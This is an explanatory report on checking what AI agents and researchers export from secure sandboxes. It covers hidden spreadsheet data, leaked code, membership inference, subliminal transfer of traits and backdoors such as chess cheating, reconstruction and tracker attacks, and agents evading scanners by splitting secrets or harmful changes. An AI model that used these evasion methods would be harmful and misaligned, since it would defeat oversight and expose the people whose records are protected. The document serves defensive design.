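The most useful changes protect equally well whether or not the exporter is honest. The operator can start by listing every way out of the sandbox, including messages to other agents and connections to internal computers, then close each one or route it through a check. UK Biobank's plan to let nothing leave the platform except through an airlock follows this approach. Testing is as important as the list, because OpenAI's agents found routes that the evaluation's design was supposed to rule out.

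A checker can also rely less on the exporter's word about each file. Rerunning the analysis would expose a file altered afterwards, but not a script that copies out patient records. Comparing the export with the protected records, as UK Biobank's analysts did with the screenshots, can catch some of that copying.

Operators also need to know which exporter broke the rules. UK Biobank could trace the listings of its data because the data carried identifiers that pointed to particular projects. A company could give each agent run its own credentials and keep a copy of every export where the agent can't change it. If an attacker took over one run, investigators could then find everything that run had sent. These records make it easier to find other harmful exports and cut off the right agent, though they don't prevent the first harmful export.

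Stopping a group of agents is much less disruptive than stopping a community of researchers. UK Biobank's closure interrupted projects around the world for months. A company that finds one bad export could hold everything from the connected agents for an hour, inspect it, and restart the work in clean sandboxes with no shared messages. But the company would need to know which agents were connected, and its records would not show an unsanctioned message board. It is safer to hold the exports of every agent that ran in the same system at the same time.

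## How are code, files and trained models checked?

Many of the things agents send out are harder to inspect than a printed table, which shows all its numbers. A spreadsheet, a code repository or a trained model can contain far more than appears on the screen, and code can do harm when somebody later runs it. Checkers can strip the hidden parts from a file, but for code and models they also need to test how the export behaves.

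### Hidden content in ordinary files

An Excel workbook can contain hidden worksheets. A pivot table, which summarises a longer list, usually keeps its own copy of that list, so deleting the original sheet may not remove the records. Pasting a chart into a report may embed the whole workbook. Word documents can keep deleted sentences as tracked changes, and photographs often include the camera's location.

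Analysts' notebooks keep results beside the code, so a researcher who printed five patients' records to check a column name will send those records out with the code unless somebody deletes them first. Git, the version-control system that GitHub is built on, keeps old versions of files. UK Biobank's *Repository Management Best Practices for Sensitive Data* warns that a deleted file remains in the history, and advises researchers to treat a private repository as public from the first day.

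A coding agent could easily leak a password through a project's version history. Suppose it writes a password into a configuration file, saves the change, then notices the password and removes it in the next change. The final version doesn't contain the password, but anyone who receives the full history can read it.

### How the Northern Ireland release passed its checks

On 3 August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) received two freedom-of-information requests through WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes the replies. One small table would have answered both requests, which asked how many officers the force had at each rank, how many staff it had at each grade, and how many of them were in temporary or acting posts.

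*Protecting From Within* (Vickers-Pearson, 2023), an independent review of what happened next, traced the file from person to person. An employee in human resources (HR) downloaded the staff list into Excel and built the answer on new sheets in the same workbook. A colleague preparing the file for release confirmed that it answered the question and contained no formulas or high-risk information, then began deleting the working sheets. The row of tabs at the bottom of the screen had scrolled, so the first tab, which held the staff list, was hidden behind three dots. The colleague left for five or ten minutes to deal with something else, then came back and deleted the tabs that were still visible, not knowing what the dots meant.

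Another HR employee did the quality check, looked at the response sheet and approved it. In the information office, one official checked that the response was complete and found no harm in it. A second official looked for harm again in the case tracker, a form that accompanied the file, then tidied the fonts and colours. The communications department received a copy and had no concerns. Five people had checked something before the file went online at about 14:30 on 8 August.

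The hidden sheet had 32 columns of information on all 9,483 officers and staff, including their surnames, initials, ranks, departments and locations. According to PSNI's *What price privacy*, which reproduces the data-protection regulator's account, the force's own officers raised the alarm at about 16:10. The website hid the file at 16:51 and deleted it at 17:27. Six days later the force said it was assuming dissident republicans had the list. Many officers in Northern Ireland hide their job even from friends, and more than 4,000 people contacted the group PSNI set up to assess threats against them.

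The Information Commissioner's Office provisionally found that the Police Service of Northern Ireland's procedures and sign-off rules were inadequate (*PSNI facing a £750k fine following spreadsheet error*, 2024). It later confirmed the £750,000 fine, which would have been £5.6 million without its policy of reducing fines for public bodies.

All five people looked at the visible table or the paperwork, so a sixth person doing the same would probably have missed the list too. A simple program could have caught it, because the staff list filled about 300,000 cells and a table of ranks and grades needs perhaps one or two hundred. The force had software meant to prevent data loss, but Vickers-Pearson recommended considering a replacement that examines a file's content as well as its classification label and selected metadata.

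The force also nearly avoided the breach by accident. The second information official tried to copy the table from the spreadsheet into the reply letter, but the letter template's formatting prevented this. If the copying had worked, the public would probably have received a letter with one table in it.

### Rebuilding a file

That official was trying to do by hand what a rebuilding tool does automatically. The exporter declares what the file should contain, such as one sheet with a column of ranks and a column of counts. Software that the exporter can't alter reads those values and writes them to a new file in a plain format. The checker inspects and releases the new file, and the original stays inside. Vickers-Pearson recommended a milder version for PSNI, with rules for answering requests that would cover flat file formats and a review for hidden data. A CSV file, for example, stores a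 single table as plain text and can't hold a second sheet.

Rebuilding a file is safer than cleaning it, because a rebuilding tool copies only what the exporter declared and so leaves out even kinds of hidden content that nobody has thought of. A cleaning tool has to cover every place where a format can hide something, and a new version of Excel may add another.

| Original | Rebuilt version | What the recipient loses |
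|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | One CSV file per declared table | Formulas, formatting, macros |
| Chart with data attached | Plain image | The ability to edit the chart |
| Report | Plain text and separate images | Layout, comments, tracked changes |
| Notebook | Code only, with results as separate files | Results shown beside the code |
| Code repository | New repository with only the current files | The history of who changed what |

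The losses matter more for some exports than others. A published table of police ranks needs no formulas, but a financial model is nearly useless without them, so its checker would have to inspect the formulas as code.

Rebuilding a file doesn't check whether the declared content should be released. If somebody had declared the staff list as the response, the tool would have produced a well-formed CSV file of 9,483 names. Rebuilding also doesn't remove a message hidden in the declared values. A conversion that produces a plain-looking file isn't necessarily a rebuild. If an official draws a black box over a name and saves the page as a PDF, the name may still be there as text underneath.

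### Protected data in published code

Scientific journals often require researchers to publish the code behind their results, and protected data can be published with it. UK Biobank first found participants' data in a public repository in 2022. According to Collins, its chief executive, the charity found more cases as journals encouraged more researchers to share code. Rocher and Morley's editorial in the medical journal *BMJ*, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, cites a *Guardian* investigation from March 2026. The newspaper reported that UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices, and that one file held hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants.

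Collins and his critics disagree about how serious this was. Collins stressed that the files contained no names or addresses and that nobody had been identified against their will. The *Guardian* found one participant's record, but she had given the newspaper the details it used. Rocher and Morley reply that records like these are often unique, and that the newspaper needed only two easily known facts. Their argument is stronger on this point because, although the participant's consent made the newspaper's test ethical, a relative or colleague who knew the same two facts could have run it without asking her.

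Secret scanning, the usual first defence, searches every file for credentials. Many credentials have a recognisable form. An Amazon Web Services access key, for example, often consists of AKIA followed by 16 more characters. Scanners look for such patterns and for long strings that look random, and some also try a suspected credential to see whether it works. It is best to scan before the code leaves the developer's computer, because a credential that has been public even briefly has to be replaced.

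The same method can look for personal data. UK Biobank's earlier *Policy for usage of online code repositories* told researchers to run a tool called git-secrets before saving code to a repository. It also suggested adding patterns for participant IDs and email addresses to the tool, and setting Git to ignore whole types of data file, such as CSV.

Participant IDs are harder to recognise than access keys. UK Biobank's have seven digits, but so do many chromosome positions, which are common in genetics code. A scanner that flags every seven-digit number will raise many false alarms. It will also miss a table of diagnoses if the researcher has deleted the ID column. A search for embedded data therefore also has to look for structures such as tables saved inside notebooks, long lists of values typed into a script and compressed archives.

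Since 30 April 2026, UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to run the charity's Git Audit Tool on new files before they post code on GitHub. The tool can also search a repository's history, and it reports files that may be sensitive. By the same date, researchers had to check their old repositories and register any public code accounts.

UK Biobank also searches GitHub, Hugging Face and several other sites every day, and aims to check new public code within 24 hours. A fast scan first searches every version of every file for patterns such as participant IDs. A group of AI agents then reads the repositories that need review. They use the project's description to work out what it does, open different file types with specialist tools, and judge whether the data are real. People validate the results. If there are participant data, UK Biobank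 asks the researcher to remove them or sends a legal notice.

This is a sensible division of work, because the scan needs few enough resources to run on everything and the agents can tell a chromosome position from a participant. But the policy gives no error rate for either stage, and both run after publication, so someone could copy a file in the first hour. The only check before publication depends on the researcher running the audit tool and acting on its report. That may work for careless researchers, who are the main problem here, but somebody who wanted to leak data could ignore the tool.

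Somebody still has to check the code that leaves UK Biobank's research platform, even if all the data stay there. The charity's code-sharing policy warns that scripts written for the platform may have run on participants' data and can carry some of it into a repository. A notebook with saved results can easily do this. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) suggests that the problem will go away once all the data stay on the platform, because researchers will have no records on their own computers that could be released with the code. Keeping the data there should at least reduce the number of large accidental uploads.

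### Code that does harm when it runs

Code that contains no protected data can still cause a disclosure later. Suppose an agent fixing a payment system adds a line that logs each customer's details to help trace an error. The code contains no customer details when it leaves the sandbox, so a secret scanner finds nothing. When the company installs the new version, the line starts copying real customers' details into a log that hundreds of employees can read.

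An enclave's checkers only search a script for confidential data, and that search would miss this. Someone also has to ask what the agent's code will do, which machine it will run on, and what it will be able to access.

Most software depends on packages that other people wrote. An automatic dependency check compares the project's list of packages and versions with databases of known flaws and malicious releases. It can also flag a package whose name differs by one letter from a popular one, a common trick. The check can't recognise a malicious package that nobody has reported yet, so a cautious team might require a person to approve every new package, much as GitHub's system refuses by default to apply an agent's changes to the package list.

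The team can also run the code in a second sandbox, with fake credentials and records, and watch which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. This would reveal the payment system's new log entries if the test included a payment. It would miss code that misbehaves only on a certain date or when it finds a real customer database. Recomputation can't show that the code is safe either, because a harmful program can match its source code exactly.

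The remaining work is reading the code. A reviewer usually sees only the changed lines, which may be dangerous because of how they combine with unchanged ones. For example, removing a permission check looks like tidying if the reviewer believes another part of the program repeats it. An AI reviewer can read the whole project each time, but it has the same weaknesses as GitHub's threat scanner.

A team can test its reviewers by planting known flaws in copies of ordinary changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. It should count leaked data and harmful behaviour separately, because a reviewer who reliably notices passwords may be poor at noticing a missing permission check, and a combined score would hide that weakness.

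### Trained models

Nobody can tell by reading a trained model's weights whether they contain personal data, because a single record may slightly affect many weights. But some models memorise records closely enough to reproduce them. UK Biobank's committee thinks there is a reasonable prospect that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce those data.

A few kinds of model contain records by design. A nearest-neighbour model makes a prediction by finding the most similar people in its training data, so its file normally includes all of that data. A decision tree may end in a branch that covers one patient, which is the same problem as a table cell with a count of one. A checker can detect both by examining the model's structure.

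For other models, the usual test is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Confirming that it was can itself be a disclosure. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who shows that a man's record was included learns his diagnosis.

The test works because models tend to be more confident about examples they have seen. In a strong version, the tester trains many copies of the model, half with the record and half without it, and compares the confidence c of the real model with both groups:

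Λ = P(c | record was in the training data) / P(c | record was not)

Suppose the copies trained with the record assign about 95% confidence to the right answer, and the copies trained without it assign about 60%. If the real model's confidence is 94%, Λ is large and the record was probably in the training data. If the two groups of copies behave alike, Λ is close to one and the tester learns almost nothing about whether the record was used.

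A checker should look at how many members (people in the training data) the test finds while mislabelling almost no outsiders, as well as at its average accuracy. For example, two models might each be tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 outsiders. On the first model, the test labels 550 of the members and 450 of the outsiders as members, so it is right 55% of the time. On the second, it labels only 20 people as members, all correctly. Its overall accuracy is just 51%, yet it has exposed 20 people with near certainty.

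British enclaves have begun to include simulated attacks on trained models in output checking. In 2022, the GRAIMATTER project proposed testing models this way before releasing them from enclaves. SACRO-ML, a companion to the SACRO software for checking tables, provides tools for running the attacks. Unlike a checker of tables, a checker running these attacks must know exactly which records the researcher trained the model on and have similar records that the researcher kept out of training. The attacks can also involve training dozens of copies of the model, which is practical for a small medical model but very expensive for a large language model.

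Passing a check shows only that a trained model withstood the attacks the checker tried. Someone may invent a better attack after the model is released, when it is too late to withdraw the file. Checkers therefore have reason to be stricter with models that anyone can download than with tables, where they can often use simple arithmetic to determine whether a cell is safe.

### Generated datasets

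Researchers and AI agents also export synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records. A generator trained on real people's records may memorise some of them and reproduce them among the invented ones. UK Biobank therefore tells researchers to generate synthetic data from published summary statistics or by simulation, never from participants' records. They must also document the method and avoid seven-digit IDs. Avoiding these IDs, which have the same format as real ones, should also reduce false alarms in the daily scan.

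A generated dataset can also affect a model that later trains on it, even if every record in it is harmless. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give a language model, the teacher, a hidden instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. They then train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

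The filter in this experiment is stricter than most output checks because it allows only short numbers separated by commas. A checker could read every line and find no mention of an animal.

The main explanation is that the teacher and student share the same internal wiring. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in some direction and slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student with the same wiring can imitate those numbers by shifting in the same direction, which also makes it love owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this with a test of ten traits. Pushing a model's activity in a trait's direction most reliably helped it predict text from the same model, and helped less with text from other models.

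### How robust is subliminal learning?

Later studies differed on when the effect occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues trained students on 10,000 lists and found that transfer disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and takes less computing, and was strongest with medium-sized add-ons. Transfer also depended on context. After training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) was the same as in training. With an empty system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

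Feng and colleagues think Nief and colleagues reached the wrong conclusion about LoRA because they didn't tune the learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the model) separately for each size of add-on. With separate tuning, the smallest add-ons transferred the most. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all adjustable. But training all the weights also passed on the preference when the researchers supplied far more lists. Penalties that kept the student close to the original model made the transfer stronger.

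This suggests that the effect is not limited to one training method. Small add-ons and large datasets are both common in practice. The effect does depend on context, but that offers little protection, since a company may well use the same system prompt in training and in deployment.

The shared model is also less essential than it first seemed. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models with a wide range of settings. They counted a transfer only when the student's preference was stronger than that of every comparison student trained on neutral numbers.

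| Teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models happens but is usually weak. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that kept only the frequency of each number. These lists still passed on 40–92% of the preference in one family of models and 5–36% in another, so scrambling the order of a dataset is not a dependable way to clean it.

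### From owls to cheating

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that a teacher model's number lists can pass on a simple backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. This is more worrying than a harmless fondness for owls. The researchers trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French 23.5% of the time when a prompt contained one of those names, and never when it contained a man's.

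In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the pieces' positions. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers without the cheating habit tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

In both of these results, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next words or symbols at each step. A file of probabilities carries much more information than a file of finished text, so a checker should be more suspicious of an export that includes probabilities. But finished text alone can be enough to pass on some traits. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to count letters in phrases, then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

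The same thing can happen with more ordinary data than lists of numbers. Feng and colleagues describe "phantom transfer", in which a teacher with a hidden preference answers everyday questions. An AI judge is told the preference and removes every answer that seems to hint at it, but students trained on the remaining answers still acquire it. Later researchers found that people and AI judges could often identify the preference by reading the filtered answers, so a better content check might stop some of this transfer. In a related method, software selects the examples in an existing dataset that best fit the hidden preference. Comparing them with the original dataset would show every example unaltered, because the bias lies in which ones the software chose.

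These experiments all transferred preferences, skills or habits, and none tested whether a list of numbers could pass on a confidential record. Subliminal learning is therefore better compared with harmful code than with a leaked table, because the danger arises when somebody uses the export.

### What a checker can do about generated data

Since reading the data isn't enough, a checker also needs to know which model generated them, what instructions it had, whether anyone had given it extra training, and which model will learn from the data. Checkers should be most careful when an agent's data will train another copy of the same model. A company could refuse to allow this unless it trusts the agent, or it could train an unrelated model instead, which would usually weaken the effect. Records of the agent's instructions have to come from the system that ran it.

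The checker can also train a test student and see how it behaves, but this test is easy to run badly. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen", the model's own name, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. They recommend asking both one-word and everyday questions. Nief and colleagues' wolf experiment shows that the test should use the same system prompt as the finished product. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) argues that what an audit can find depends on where in the network the signal travels.

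A backdoor is even harder to detect, because the tester has to guess the trigger. If Dubiński and colleagues had tested their student model only on prompts with men's names, they would have recorded no French.

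## Can harmless outputs add up to a disclosure?

Two outputs that each pass every test can reveal a protected value when someone compares them. Suppose a researcher publishes the average salary of 20 people at a company, £30,000, and later the average for the same 20 people and one colleague, £31,000. Both averages meet a minimum threshold of ten people. But the 20 people earn £600,000 in total and the 21 earn £651,000, so the colleague earns £51,000.

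This is called differencing. A higher threshold wouldn't prevent it, because the subtraction works just as well with groups of 1,000 and 1,001 people. Rounding gives more protection. If the researcher had rounded both averages to the nearest £1,000, the smaller group's total could be anything from £590,000 to £610,000 and the larger group's from £640,500 to £661,500. A reader would learn only that the colleague earns between £30,500 and £71,500.

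### Trackers

An attacker can set up the subtraction on purpose. Designers of early statistical databases tried to protect individuals by refusing any question that covered too few people. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that an attacker can almost always get around this rule.

Their example is a database of 12 university employees that answers only questions covering between two and ten people. It needs the upper limit because anyone who knew the total salary of all 12 and the total for 11 of them could work out the twelfth person's salary. Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the system refuses to give the total salary for that group. The attacker instead asks for the total salary of all women, which is $90,000, and of all women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. These questions cover five and four people, so the system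 answers both. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

The group "women who are not computer science professors" is called a tracker. It works only against Dodd, and the attacker has to know something about her to construct it. A general tracker works against everyone. It can be any group of middling size, such as the seven men in this database. If T is the tracker and C is the group the system refuses to discuss, then

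total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(everyone)

The men earn $104,000 in total and the women $90,000, so everyone together earns $194,000. The attacker asks for the total for people who are men or female computer science professors ($119,000), and then for people who are women or female computer science professors ($90,000). These answers add up to $209,000. They count Dodd, the only female computer science professor, twice and everybody else once, so the $15,000 difference from the total for everyone is her salary.

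Raising the minimum group size doesn't help much. In a database of 10,000 patients with a minimum of ten, any group of 20 to 9,980 patients can serve as a general tracker. Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker exists whenever the minimum is at most a quarter of the database and the people in it are varied enough. A pair of trackers can work against minimums of up to a third of the database. A higher minimum would block most of the queries that make the database useful.

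### How much noise is enough?

The system could instead give slightly wrong answers, but computer scientists proved in 2003 that small errors are not enough if an attacker can ask many questions. Suppose a database holds one secret yes-or-no fact about each of n people, and an attacker can ask how many people in any chosen group have a "yes". If the errors are always well below the square root of n, the attacker can reconstruct nearly the whole database. To prevent this for a million people, the errors would have to reach roughly 1,000.

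The attacker does this by eliminating guesses. If a guess at the database is wrong about many people, its counts for some groups will be off, typically by about the square root of the number of mistakes. If the noise is smaller than that, the attacker can discard the guess. After enough questions, the only guesses left are nearly correct.

The proof assumes that the attacker can ask about any list of people, which few real services allow. TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' online tool for census tables, lets users choose people only by characteristics such as age and suburb. It adds a small random error to each count and hides very low counts. The error is the same whenever two questions cover exactly the same people, so nobody can remove it by repeating a question and averaging the answers. Ritchie and Smith (2018), in *Confidentiality and linked data*, wrote that using consistent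 errors of this kind removed the chance of undoing the errors by comparing tables.

Two months later, Asghar and Kaafar (2019) showed how to remove the noise in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*. Suppose an attacker wants the exact number of people in a suburb. The attacker splits the residents into two sets of age groups, asks for both counts and adds them, then repeats this with different splits. The true total is always the same, but each split covers different sets of people, so the system adds fresh noise. Ten age groups can form 511 different splits. If the noise is at most two in either direction, the sum from one split is typically off by about two, while the average over 200 splits is typically off by about 0.14. Rounding that average to the nearest whole number almost always gives the true count.

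An attacker can work out a count that the system has hidden, such as a count of one for men in their thirties, by taking an exact total that includes that age group and subtracting another that leaves it out.

For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar tested their attack on invented records, through an interface that ran TableBuilder's algorithm, instead of on the live census service. With 400 questions per count, they recovered all 107 counts in a column, including six that the system had hidden for being too low. With 100 questions per count, they recovered 104. They also tested a public extract from US census data with noise of up to five, and recovered about 93% of the ages using 500 questions per count.

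The Australian bureau acknowledged that the attack applied to TableBuilder. It said it planned to limit how many questions each user could ask, give unregistered users less detail and monitor the logs. Asghar and Kaafar welcomed tighter access but doubted that limits or monitoring would work. A limit low enough to stop the attack would frustrate ordinary users, and an attacker can mix the attack's questions with innocent ones. Ritchie and Smith are more confident, and write that organisations can easily track and block unlimited repeat queries. That may be true when someone keeps asking the same question, but an attacker can carry out this attack without repeating any.

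### Rebuilding the US census

The largest test of reconstruction used published statistics from the 2010 US census. Before publishing the tables, the US Census Bureau swapped some households' locations to protect unusual residents. It then released more than 150 billion statistics, many of them about single census blocks. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tried to turn 34 of the 180 sets of tables back into individual records. Most of the team had worked for the Bureau or still did.

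Reconstructing the records of a small block's residents doesn't require a computer. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table shows that this person was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and another that he was not Hispanic. Together, the tables give a complete record that no single table contains. For larger blocks, the team used software to find a list of residents that fits all the tables.

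An attacker also needs to know whether some other list would fit the same tables. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions were possible, so any single one proved little. Abowd and colleagues calculated how much two lists that fit the same tables could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, they couldn't differ at all, provided that older people's ages were grouped into bands. The calculation uses only published tables, so an attacker can tell which records are certain to match the Bureau's swapped file. Muralidhar's objection does apply to the other blocks, but the possible differences there are limited, and two reconstructions of the whole country could disagree on at most about a fifth of the records.

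A few extra tables can also make it possible to reconstruct many more records. With 32 sets of tables, the team could reconstruct the records of 82.9 million people with certainty. Two more sets, both about race, added 14.3 million.

The team then matched the reconstructed records to files of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. They focused on residents who were the only person of their sex and age band on the block and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one there. In the perfectly reconstructed blocks, they inferred the census answers of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. They measured accuracy against the original answers, from before households were swapped, so the swapping had done little to protect this group.

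### What did the census attack prove?

Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, point out that nobody has documented a case of someone being identified from published census tables. They also show that most people's records can be reconstructed from a few tables with simple arithmetic. They take this as evidence against the Census Bureau's claim that better computers had created a new danger. The criticism is fair, but the attack is no less of a risk because it needs only arithmetic.

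Muralidhar and Ruggles raise a more serious objection to the name matching. If ten white, non-Hispanic women aged 22 to 24 live on a block, an attacker can attach their names to the ten identical records in any order and every match will look correct, though the attacker has learned nothing about any one of them. They calculate that only 17.4% of the population is unique by sex and age group, while the Bureau had reported provisional matches for 97%.

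Other critics compared the attack with chance. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper filled imaginary blocks with people of random ages and sexes. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would correctly classify about 78% of people. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) reports that this method matched 41% of records on average, compared with 45% for the Bureau's attack using commercial data. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) replies that the simulation instead measures the chance that somebody of a given age and sex lives on a random block.

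The critics are right that a high overall match rate proves little, because most people resemble their neighbours. But this objection doesn't apply to the 3.4 million unusual residents, about 1% of the population. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity on the block would be wrong for every one of them, so the tables must have revealed their answers. The attack shows that these people's data was exposed, but not that anyone outside the Bureau exploited it.

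It is less clear whether the same method would reveal more sensitive facts. Abowd and colleagues warn that tables about households could reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, but they didn't reconstruct those details. Muralidhar and Ruggles think many different solutions would fit the published tables, because none of them combine household relationships with all the other characteristics.

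### Why not compare every new output with the old ones?

Checking outputs separately can fail even when one organisation controls all of them. Ritchie and Smith describe a 2011 exercise in which the University of the West of England attacked a well-known set of published statistics. The publisher had divided a large table into smaller ones and used software to hide the risky cells. The university's team recombined the tables and ran a program that narrowed the possible range of each hidden value. The program recovered every hidden value to the same precision as the published figures.

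Comparing each new output with everything released before soon becomes impractical, as Green and colleagues explain in their Eurostat study. A new output may be harmless next to any single earlier output but reveal something in combination with two or three of them, so the check must cover combinations of earlier outputs. If an enclave has released 10,000 outputs, they form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three. At 1,000 comparisons a second, checking one new output against all the pairs would take 14 hours, and against all the sets of three, more than five years.

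To find disclosures that arise from combining outputs, software needs information about what the outputs mean as well as enough computing power for the arithmetic. Suppose one table gives a maximum salary of €25,000 for people aged 18 to 23 and another gives €35,000 for people aged 18 to 24. At least one person aged 24 must earn €35,000, but a program can infer this only if it can determine that one age range contains the other and that both tables describe the same people. If the tables come from surveys collected several months apart, the conclusion is only probable, because some people will have had birthdays between the surveys.

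Enclaves therefore limit the search, for example to the same researcher's recent outputs or to outputs from the same dataset. With 200 earlier outputs, there are only 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three. But a search limited to one researcher misses cases where two colleagues' tables differ by one patient, a search limited to one dataset misses other datasets about the same people, and a search limited to recent outputs misses older tables that anyone can still download. No search can establish that a table will stay safe, because future outputs could be combined with it.

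Experts disagree about how much this weakens protection. According to Ritchie and Smith, traditional specialists worry about the growing number of uncontrolled tables, while others argue that more tables create a "sea of confusion" that protects people. Researchers clean their data in different ways, so two published tables rarely differ by exactly one known person. Ritchie and Smith have tried and failed to reproduce published results using the researchers' own data and code.

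This is a good reason to expect few accidental disclosures, but it offers little protection against an exporter who chooses the differences. Ritchie and Smith dismiss the idea of someone releasing a table from one enclave and the same table with one extra person from another, because anyone able to do so can already see the data. But the exporter may be acting for someone who can't. The people who advertised UK Biobank's records wanted to sell them to outsiders, and an attacker who plants instructions in an agent's files uses the agent's access to get data the attacker can't see.

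### Differential privacy as a running budget

Differential privacy avoids searching through past outputs. It limits how much each answer can depend on any one person and keeps a running total. The limit is a number called epsilon (ε). For any two databases that differ in one person's record, and any possible result,

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

At ε = 0.1, including someone's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. To achieve this for a count, software adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε, which here is ten. Noise of that size hardly affects a count of 50,000 people with diabetes, but it can ruin a count of 15 at one clinic.

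Each answer uses up some of the budget. Under basic composition, the epsilons add up, so ten answers at 0.1 cost 1 in total. Advanced composition gives a lower total for many small answers, because their effects seldom all point the same way. In return, it allows a small probability, δ, that the limit fails. For k answers,

total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 0.1 for each answer and δ set at one in a million, the totals are:

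| Answers | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 |

Both limits are valid, so software can use whichever is lower. For ten answers, the basic limit is lower. For many answers, the noise in each has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of answers to keep the total from growing. Asghar and Kaafar found that noise must grow at the same rate to resist their averaging attack.

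The difficulty is choosing the size of the budget. The Census Bureau adopted a relaxed form of differential privacy for its 2020 census. According to Muralidhar and Ruggles, it first chose an epsilon of 4.2, but users complained that the trial data were inaccurate, and it eventually settled on 39.91 for data about individuals. At that level, e^ε is about 200 million billion. This is a limit on how much one record could change the probability of a result, and a limit that high makes the formal guarantee almost empty. Disclosure may still be unlikely, so Muralidhar and Ruggles are misleading when they present the figure as the odds of a disclosure. Abowd and colleagues report that the 2020 system defeated their reconstruction attacks.

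The noise also produced strange results. Muralidhar and Ruggles list blocks with children but no adults, and residents on blocks entirely under water. They conclude that the Bureau achieved neither privacy nor accuracy. The noise's success against reconstruction suggests that their conclusion is too harsh about privacy, but the experience shows that users will press for a larger budget once they see how a small one distorts their tables.

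### Where a budget suits agents

A privacy budget would suit an agent that repeatedly asks for counts or averages from a confidential database. The agent would send each question to a tool outside its sandbox, which would add noise to the answer, deduct the privacy loss from the budget, and stop answering once the budget ran out. If the agent repeated a question, the tool could return the saved answer without deducting from the budget again, which would be useful because agents often rerun their scripts after an error.

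The budget has to be set per dataset, not per agent. Suppose a company gives 50 agents a budget of 1 each. If they share their answers, the total privacy loss under basic composition is 50, even though each agent kept to its limit. A shared budget prevents this, but it lets one badly written agent use it all in an hour and leave none for the others. The company could reserve part of the budget for each project.

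Differential privacy doesn't work for most of the code and prose that agents export. Software can add three to a count and the count is still useful, but a configuration file with a slightly wrong password is not. It is also hard to calculate how much a paragraph depends on one customer's record, especially if a language model wrote the paragraph after reading thousands of records.

Differential privacy also protects the wrong thing in many business settings. A company's total number of customers may be a trade secret, but adding or removing one customer barely changes it, so a differentially private system would publish it almost exactly. Dwork explains in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that the method addresses a problem that remains after an organisation has controlled who can access information and where it flows, so an agent's sandbox still needs those controls.

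### Many messages, agents and accounts

Agents can produce a long history of comments quickly. Fifty agents that each post one comment an hour would produce 10,000 in less than nine days. Each comment might be harmless on its own. One might say that the customer affected by a bug is an energy company, another might mention an office in Aberdeen, and a third might say that the company has about 40 employees. Together, the three comments may identify the customer even though none of them names it.

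An agent can also split a secret deliberately. A scanner that detects a 32-character password may miss four eight-character fragments, particularly if they appear in separate comments on different days. The attacker doesn't need to hide the fragments as long as the scanner never checks them together.

Harmful tasks can be split in the same way. Suppose one agent makes a payment program log customers' details to help trace an error, as in the earlier example. A week later, another agent makes the log's folder readable from the internet so that colleagues can download reports. A reviewer could reasonably approve each change after looking only at the lines it affects. Together, the two changes expose the customers' details, even if neither agent intends it.

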